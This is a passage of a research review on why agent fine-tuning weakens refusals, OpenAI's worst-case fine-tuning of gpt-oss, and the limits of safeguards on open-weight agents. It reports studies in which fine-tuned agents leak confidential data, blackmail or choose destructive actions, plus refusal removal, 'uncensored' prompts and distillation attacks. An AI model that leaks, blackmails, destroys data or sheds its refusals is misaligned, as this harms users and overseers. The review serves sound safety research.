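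The absolute refusal rates are less informative than the changes in them. The web agents had instructions to "try your best not to reject user's demand", which probably lowered their refusal rates both before and after training. Elsewhere the paper reports 76% harmful completion and no refusals for what seems to be the same Llama web agent, so any single figure could be off by ten points or more.

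### Why refusals weaken

One likely cause is that every training example shows the agent acting. Refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a response. All of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot", and after fine-tuning the model became much more likely to open with an action. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, so it could still refuse when given the opening words.

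Another possibility is that the models learned to refuse in chat but never fully learned to refuse as agents. An agent's input, with its tool descriptions and pages of HTML, looks quite unlike a conversation. This weakness exists before any fine-tuning. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused around 90% of harmful questions but less than 20% of harmful agent tasks. Newer models have the same problem to a smaller degree. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), giving tools to open-weight models that process images raised their average rate of failed refusals from 40.7% to 47.7%, without any fine-tuning.

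*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of both search access and training. An untrained model produced harmful outputs up to twice as often when it could search the web as when it answered directly. Training it to answer factual questions correctly raised the rate to as much as three times the original.

A third explanation is that narrow training data makes a model drift away from its earlier behavior, perhaps until it forgets which requests are harmful. Narrow data can have broad effects when it is harmful. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small model on questions about photographs of faces. When 10% of the examples had racist answers, the model's misalignment score on unrelated questions about images rose from 1.4 to 39.1 out of 100. But the KAIST training data contained no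 harmful examples like these.

The evidence mostly suggests that models fine-tuned on harmless data can still recognize harmful requests, even when they refuse fewer of them. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the original models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the request, the same probes worked about as well on every fine-tuned version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the others.

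These were chat models trained on chat and question-answering data, and the probes can't show what causes a refusal. But the KAIST team found a similar pattern in its web agents. The agents' internal activity, averaged over the tokens of a harmful request, still indicated that the request was harmful, but the activity at the last token before the response indicated that it was harmless.

Narrow training data doesn't seem to be the main problem either. In the main experiment by Cao and colleagues, three broad collections of instructions and answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 runs, while two narrow sets, of mathematics and medical questions, did so in only 3 of 42. Agent trajectories are narrow in subject, but like the broad collections, they show the model always doing what the user asks. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to Llama 3.1 8B from the mathematics set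 that left its refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

Results from RL also support the first explanation. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer harmless questions by searching. In ordinary tests, Qwen refused as strongly as before, scoring 92.5 out of 100 compared with 91.8 before the training. But when a search came before the model had a chance to refuse, the RL models kept searching for harmful material, and the safety scores of their queries were up to about 69% lower than those of the starting models. RL had rewarded queries that closely matched the question, whereas earlier safety training had taught the models to turn a harmful request into a safer query.

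These results make it unlikely that the models forget what is harmful. The studies don't separate the effect of the habit of acting from that of the gap between chat and agent formats, and the two could easily reinforce each other. Separating them would require training on the same tasks in both formats, which none of the studies did.

### Misalignment that survives filtering

An agent can also cause harm that nobody requested. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, July 2026) studied whether synthetic trajectories can teach agents to do so. Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent does its job but also interferes with others. In one, an agent analyzing students' work finds another program using the processor and lowers its priority. Gemini then removed the harmful steps to make a second dataset. A third dataset was harmless from the start, and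 ToolACE, the public function-calling dataset, was used for comparison.

Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and ran Anthropic's tests for agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent may leak confidential information or use blackmail. Each figure below comes from 1,000 runs.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
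| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful, with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. The blackmail rate never exceeded 2.6%, and the models showed no scheming in separate tests.

The fine-tuned models, including the one trained on ToolACE, also did worse on general safety tests, which cover hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness. With one exception, their scores fell by similar amounts, yet the model trained on filtered data leaked more than three times as often as the one trained on ToolACE. This suggests two separate effects. Fine-tuning seems to reduce general safety whatever the data, while the amount of leaking depends on which model wrote the trajectories and what instructions that model was given. A developer who ran only the general tests would miss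 the differences in leaking.

It is unclear how the trait survives filtering. The filter did not change the system messages, so the filtered examples still listed the resource-checking tools that the harmful versions had used. Dixit found nothing suspicious in the tool names, but the order or choice of the remaining steps could transmit the trait. The experiment used one starting model, trajectories with no written reasoning, and a single prompt for each misalignment scenario, so the exact rates may not hold in other setups.

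Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found a similar effect in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher model to delete things, then had it write 400 trajectories for tasks such as reading files and preparing reports. They removed every trajectory that mentioned deletion or anything like it. A student model trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the model without this training. In tests with working tools and multiple turns, 33.9% of the student's attempts destroyed something, compared with 6.4% without the training.

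These trajectories also came with a list of tools that included destructive ones. But in a second experiment, where the habit was a preference for a particular command that changes file permissions, the student still picked up the habit when the list contained only read-only tools. The size of the effect varied greatly, with rates from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs of the main experiment.

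Dang and colleagues also trained a student on data from a teacher that had learned to use reversible actions on the same tasks. This let them separate the general effect of copying a teacher from the effect of the other teacher's bad habit. When agents could investigate before acting, only the effect of the habit remained.

Most projects in the earlier sections either filter trajectories by whether the teacher succeeded or don't filter them at all. Neither approach would catch a trait like this, so the choice of teacher affects a student's safety as well as its skill.

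### Starting the response with a safer sentence

The KAIST team's remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), relies on the importance of a response's first words. The scaffold writes the opening sentence of the agent's response, and the model continues from there. "I can't" is a poor choice of opening because it cut Llama's success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%, and on household tasks from 84.3% to 46.8%.

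PING therefore searches for a better sentence. GPT-4o proposes several candidates, and the software tries each on a few harmless and harmful tasks. A candidate's score is the share of harmless tasks the agent does not refuse plus the share of harmful tasks it refuses, so a perfect score is 2. GPT-4o is then given the best candidates and writes new ones. Good sentences usually appeared within three or four rounds. The highest-scoring sentences typically commit the agent to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones.

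On average, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68 percentage points for the web agents and 45 for the coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.8%. Llama's web agent completed 9.5% of the harmful tasks, down from 61.9%. Results varied much more among the coding agents. With PING, Gemini refused 69% of harmful requests, GLM 64%, Llama 36% and Qwen 30%. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests, raised refusals by about 5 more points on average.

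The team chose the sentences using tasks from the same safety benchmarks as the final test, so PING might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm. The position of the sentence also matters. With a similar sentence at the end of the user's prompt, Llama's web agent refused only 14% of harmful tasks, compared with 79% with PING.

### Putting safety into the training

Mixing safety examples into the training data changes the model itself. Zhang and colleagues combined 4,956 harmful agent requests, each answered with a refusal, with 13,793 harmless examples, including 1,840 from ToolACE. They tested three models on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

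| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small v3.2 | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Qwen's training data needed both harmful requests to refuse and harmless tasks to carry out. Most of the safety gain disappeared without the harmful requests, and Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35% without the generated harmless examples.

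The same idea works with RL. Zhan and colleagues mixed harmful requests into the training of a search agent and rewarded both safe queries and safe, helpful answers. This cut harmful outputs by over 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model and kept its accuracy on ordinary questions close to that of an agent trained only for accuracy. Yang and colleagues used no harmful requests during RL and instead penalized queries that moved the model's internal activity in a direction they had linked to harmful searches. This restored search safety to the starting model's level with only 0.3% more computation. *RefusalGuard* also describes a way to protect the internal structure behind refusals during fine-tuning.

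Safety training done in an agent setting may also survive later training for helpfulness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open-weight models to prefer safe trajectories and then to prefer helpful ones. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after the second stage. Safety here mostly meant carrying out legitimate requests carefully, such as checking a patient's records before changing a dose. Before this training, Plaut tested 19 open-weight models, and all of them did badly at this, tending to act at the first opportunity. The experiment used a single benchmark, and the helpfulness training may have been too weak to undo much.

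All of these remedies depend on whoever fine-tunes the model choosing to use them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish safety examples but can't make anyone include them. PING's sentence is part of the scaffold, so anyone running the model can delete it without any training. The remedies add little work for a company that wants a safe agent, but they don't protect against someone who trains a model specifically to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss to estimate the worst case.

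## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Ordinary agent training can weaken refusals by accident, but someone planning misuse would remove them deliberately and then train the model for that misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to find out how capable such a person could make gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, at harmful tasks. Before releasing the model, OpenAI's researchers did this training themselves, tested the results and kept those versions private. The training made the model considerably more capable on tests of hazardous biology, mostly because it no longer refused and had practised browsing the web, but hardly any better at hacking.

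OpenAI tested a retrained version of gpt-oss because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to how a retrained version will behave.

### The imagined misuser

The study assumes a group with technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. At $2 per GPU-hour, even $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, about 54 times what DeepSWE's training used.

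It also assumes that the group could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Computing cost alone doesn't justify this assumption. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $4.2 million at the same price, also a seven-figure sum. The group must therefore mainly lack expertise, data and money for failed attempts. A government or large company with all of these could train its own model and would have less need for gpt-oss.

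OpenAI judged the results against the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would presumably be below High too. OpenAI had already begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025.

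### Biology: higher scores, mostly from lost refusals and browsing

Further RL brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. The researchers then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. This table compares the resulting model with human experts, o3 and three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

| Test | Expert benchmark | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
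|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them. Its score above the expert benchmark after fine-tuning therefore at least partly reflects knowledge it already had. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing. They built extra training data for finding errors in lab procedures, where the model was furthest behind experts, but it still did not match them.

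Some of the expert benchmarks are harder to beat than others. The 80% for hands-on knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, which is higher than most individual experts would get. OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, so the fine-tuned model scored higher than most of the experts.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the models on four more sets of questions. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included agent tasks and manual probing, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

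OpenAI had also removed hazardous texts from the model's original training data and roughly halved some of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. The two did about equally well in biology, so halving the data seems to have offered little protection.

### Cybersecurity: almost no improvement

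For hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string of text. They gave gpt-oss a command line and a browser, trained it on 264 of these challenges, and held back a professional-level set for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model was still about 3 points below o3.

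OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful trajectories from a precursor to o3, and a scaffold that generated several possible next actions and had the model choose the best. Neither these methods nor picking the best of several attempts added more than four percentage points.

A determined attacker could keep retrying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with this formula, in which k is the number of attempts and p is the chance of success on one:

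pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

If attempts were independent, α would be 1. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same challenges, so extra attempts help less. With a hypothetical α of 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would help only as much as about 19 independent ones. The researchers' fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code on a private machine, but hundreds of failed break-ins to a live system would probably attract attention.

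The hardest tests were five simulated computer networks, where the agent had to chain several weaknesses together to reach a goal. Without hints, every model scored zero, including o3. The paper reports some success with hints, but a caption in the model card reports none. OpenAI made 30 attempts at each test. Thirty straight failures on a single network are still compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%, but failure on all five makes it very unlikely that the rate is that high on every network.

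### Why training helped so little

Removing refusals and using a browser had helped in biology but did little for hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses of agents and had little to do with security knowledge. The agent started slow commands and ran out of time, made errors in its tool calls, ignored hints, or abandoned a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to overcome these weaknesses before release, using RL methods similar to those behind o3 to teach it to browse, run Python and call arbitrary functions. Wallace and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that training on a few hundred hacking puzzles added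 little.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test would require giving the same hacking training to a version of gpt-oss without the earlier agent training. The small dataset could also explain part of the results, since DeepSWE's developers used 4,500 tasks, about 17 times as many.

If the explanation is right, a weaker starting model should gain much more from the same training. The coding agents in earlier sections show this pattern. SERA's training roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-Master's weaker starting model gained even more. As released, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% on the same test at its highest reasoning setting. The scaffolds differed, but even after training, the weaker models scored roughly the same as the released gpt-oss-120b or lower.

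The risk of misuse therefore depends on the level the model reaches after fine-tuning, not on how much it improved. A developer has more reason to run a worst-case test if its model has had little agent training, because the released version could score far below what others can get from it with fine-tuning. However, someone who wants to misuse a model can choose any starting model, and would normally choose the strongest available.

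The failures also suggest that people with no harmful purpose could produce much of the relevant improvement. Wallace and colleagues note that training for ordinary science or security work can produce dangerous skills as a by-product. For example, learning to manage its time and recover from errors makes an agent better at both fixing software and breaking into it.

### How firm the conclusion is

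The true worst case is probably somewhat worse than the one OpenAI measured. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and uneven. The hacking data had many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were also simple, and other studies had found that agents do better when a scaffold keeps track of progress and divides the work among several agents. Some of the scores have margins of error several points wide, so models with close scores are hard to tell apart.

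The tests also measure the risk only indirectly. Most of the biology tests are harmless questions about steps that an attacker would find difficult. Neither a high score nor one just below o3's establishes whether a novice could complete those steps in a laboratory.

The comparison with open-weight rivals is biased in a different way, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and in OpenAI's own biology tests the rivals had no browser. With the same fine-tuning and a browser, the rivals would probably have scored higher, reducing gpt-oss's lead. This strengthens the claim that releasing gpt-oss added little to what was already available. It also means that the most dangerous fine-tuned model possible in August 2025 may have been based on another company's model.

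OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in the outcome. It asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. The changes included a new test of lab errors, which used material that wasn't online, and trials with stronger scaffolds. An internal safety group then concluded that the fine-tuned model was below High in both fields.

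### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI's decision relied on both absolute risk, the harm people could do with the model, and marginal risk, the harm they could do with it that they couldn't already do with existing models. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, and judged it to be small.

The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents very little if an equally capable one is already free to download. But marginal risk depends on what other developers have released, so it can fall without the model becoming any safer. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned version generally ahead of R1. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI ran follow-up tests and found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss now added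 less to what was available.

If every developer reasons this way, small steps can add up. Suppose ten open-weight models are released in turn, and each scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the available level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They also thought that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

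A fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent that drift, but a developer that stops at the limit while others continue gives up the benefits of its release and may not reduce the danger.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The comparison with o3 is now out of date. In late 2025, progress among open-weight models still looked gradual. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that November's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. Open-weight models improved much more in 2026.

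*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on 70 short hacking tasks and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks. CAISI (2026) separately judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6.

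The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released a month later, got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. OpenAI used five other networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but every model in its study had failed on short chains without hints a year earlier.

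CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. CAISI tested this in a simulation with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best closed models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

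Those closed models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, and the two most reliable completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard and failures were independent, one success in ten would imply about 93% reliability per step, and six or seven in ten would imply 98% to 99%. Ten attempts are too few for precise figures, but a modest difference in reliability at each step could explain most of the gap.

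*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reaches a similar view. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve one, though it solved none of the harder problems that involve finding flaws in real software. Irregular attributes the model's remaining gap with the best closed models mostly to reliability over long tasks and less to security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues had found much the same weakness in gpt-oss. AISI is more cautious, and notes that where an agent stalls doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or general agent skill.

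The most recent result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public about five months later, in November.

Newer starting models have thus added far more hacking ability than OpenAI's fine-tuning did. But the 2026 assessments don't repeat OpenAI's experiment. AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability in its July tests, and says its results are probably slight underestimates. It isn't known how much hacking ability a well-funded misuser could add to Kimi K3 by fine-tuning it. Updating all of its 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or 560 H100s. At $2 an hour each, $1 million would rent them for about five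 weeks.

There is less public evidence on open-weight models in biology than in hacking, the only area AISI's comparison covers. Closed models, however, have moved well beyond the level in OpenAI's study. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at solving laboratory problems, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss had fallen short. On a virology test where experts score about 22%, o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% with some safeguards switched off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

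SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by about four months. If that holds for biology, the best open-weight models are already well ahead of o3. SecureBio also tested 52 open and closed models on prompts that experts wrote about dangerous biology. Even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of them, so someone misusing one of these models would have fewer refusals to remove than OpenAI's researchers did.

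## Open-weight agents outside the developer's control

In 2023, people usually had to train an open-weight model before it could act as an agent. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 already work as agents when they are released, so their developers give up most of their control at that point, before any fine-tuning.

### Three routes to an agent

The cheapest way to make an agent is to put a model in a scaffold without training it. A model that follows instructions well can make some use of the tools, as Llama 3 8B did, but tends to fail on longer tasks. Fine-tuning, which most of the projects described so far used, improves on this. A person can also download a model that its developer already trained to use tools. It still needs a scaffold, but free ones are easy to find.

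The leading open releases of 2026 are already trained to use tools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified without further training, while SERA's best student model reached 54.2% after further training. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 worked through long simulated hacking attacks as released. In an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes, Alibaba promises "flagship-level agentic coding performance" from Qwen3.6-27B and places it ahead of the company's previous open flagship, which has nearly 15 times as many parameters. Willison calls these big claims, but they show what Alibaba was aiming for. Focusing on agent work can come at the expense of other abilities. An October 2025 review of MiniMax M2, which Willison also quotes, lists tool use among the model's strengths but suggests that it may do worse than its rivals on some general tasks, a pattern the reviewer also sees in other recent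 open releases.

Outsiders' fine-tuning is still useful for making small, cheap or specialized agents. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, China's open-weight developers prioritize efficient models that others can adapt. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The summarizing model is fine-tuned, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). At that volume, a small model that does one job well can save a lot of money. But the cases where fine-tuning helps keep changing, because a newer small model may beat a fine-tuned older one, as Qwen3.5-27B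 did on Terminal-Bench before anyone outside Alibaba had trained it.

### What survives a download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse requests, monitor how customers use it, close accounts, and update or withdraw the model.

Refusals are the only one of these safeguards that comes with the weights, and whoever holds the weights can remove them. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, with weights edited to suppress refusals. Removing refusals costs more for a very large model, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the price for a recent Zhipu AI model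 at only a few thousand dollars of computing.

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer receives no record of what it does. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan of the internet for servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or at work. The scan found 175,108 servers in 130 countries that strangers could reach. Over 48% advertised tool calling, although this may mean only that the installed model supports it, not that any tools are attached. At least 201 used a standard "uncensored" prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training. The count covers only servers that their owners had exposed to the internet, perhaps often by accident, since it takes only one change of settings. Nobody knows how many private servers there are.

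Account bans also don't work against people who run the model themselves, because they have no account to close. But many users rent access to open-weight models from a hosting company, which can monitor traffic and ban customers. A banned customer can still move to another host or to private hardware.

Updates reach only the people who choose to install them. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version, but older copies keep working as before. This is partly an advantage for a business, since the model it has tested won't change unexpectedly.

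Withdrawing a model can stop new downloads from its official page, but not from copies elsewhere. The chairmen of the two House committees point out that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes its origin hard to trace. They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep future weights from spreading but would not affect those already released.

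Deciding whether to release a model is therefore the developer's strongest means of control. The decision affects many users at once, because the exposed servers mostly run the same few model families. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 ranked first, second and third in every count SentinelLABS made.

### What still limits the agent

Memory is the first constraint on running an open model. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits, as most of the exposed servers do, shrinks Qwen3.6-27B to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. MiniMax M2 is fast because it uses only 10 billion parameters for each token, but the computer must hold all 200 billion in memory, which takes 100 gigabytes. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 H100s. Renting those at $2 an hour each would cost about $860 a day. These hardware requirements keep the strongest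 models away from hobbyists but not from companies, governments or well-funded criminals. The most common size on the exposed servers was 8 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

Long tasks remain a problem even for people with enough hardware. Kimi K3 finished only one of ten attempts at a long simulated attack.

An agent also needs access to things that other people control, such as a payment account to buy goods, a mail service to send bulk messages, or machines from which to attack a network. Banks, website operators and hosting companies can refuse or cut off that access without knowing which model is behind a request. The exposed servers weaken this barrier a little. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could run their own jobs on them for free, and that traffic from home internet connections looks like an ordinary person's. About 5,000 of the servers were both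 capable and reliably online. They might suit spam or phishing better than a long attack, because most of them run small models.

### Restricting access to teachers

One way to make agent skills harder to add is to restrict access to the strongest models that could serve as teachers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting outputs from its model Claude to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

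| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for RL, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Banning accounts helped only briefly because the services that resold access replaced them. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

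Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It writes that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but does not quantify this. The accusation also drew some mockery. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) ran under a headline ending "How the turn tables", presumably a dig at AI companies' own use of other people's work.

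Anthropic's detection methods look for huge volumes of repetitive prompts from coordinated accounts, so a small project would be much harder to spot. SERA's first 400 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score by 9 points. At SWE-smith's average of 35 calls per trajectory, generating 400 would take 14,000 exchanges, less than a thousandth of the number Anthropic counted.

Hiding the teacher's reasoning might work better than banning accounts. When SERA's developers deleted the reasoning from their trajectories, training on them no longer improved the model. Anthropic's account suggests that its rivals also knew the reasoning was valuable, since DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

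Outsiders don't need Claude as a teacher model. SERA's main teachers were open-weight GLM models, which show their reasoning and run on rented chips, and no company can cut off access to them by closing an account. Restricting closed teachers could still slow the large developers that release open models, and so limit how good the next open teachers become, but people would keep the teachers they have already downloaded.

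### Making a model resist training

Developers can also try to make the weights harder to misuse. Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a safeguard in place when someone fine-tunes the model. Data filtering removes dangerous texts before training. Casper reports that curating the training data improves resistance to tampering about tenfold, but he says current techniques withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

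That is very little training. If each step processes 32 trajectories of 20,000 tokens, 200 steps on a 32-billion-parameter model would take one H100 about 17 hours and cost $34. Casper gave these figures in November 2025. A better method may have appeared since, but it would have to be hundreds of times better to make the attack expensive.

Filtering training data suits knowledge that is rare and easy to identify, such as the details of a dangerous laboratory procedure. An attacker then has to find those details and supply them to the model. Developers can't remove a similar set of texts to prevent tool use, because it draws on the same abilities that make a model useful: reading instructions, writing code, planning and recovering from errors. An agent with a browser can also look up some of what a filter removed, as the biology results for gpt-oss suggest.

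A developer could instead leave out the agent training. Outsiders would then have to add the skill themselves. DeepSWE shows that they can, but also that they would probably fall short of the leading releases, whose developers can afford far more practice environments. But customers want agents, so a developer that left out this training would lose them to one that included it. Making the model resist all fine-tuning would also drive customers away, because being able to adapt the model is one of the main reasons companies choose open weights.

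A narrower target is more promising. A developer could filter out detailed material on attacking particular systems while keeping general coding skill, or train the model to resist fine-tuning on attacks. These measures might stop casual misuse, but they would do less to prevent misuse of a capable coding agent with a browser, because ordinary coding skill also helps with hacking.

### Open-weight agents in use

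It is hard to measure how widely people use open-weight agents, because someone who downloads a model may never pay its developer. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year before March 2026, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, but download counts don't record what people use the models for. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from 1 October 2026, researchers say that China's adoption of open weights is narrowing its AI capability gap with the United States.

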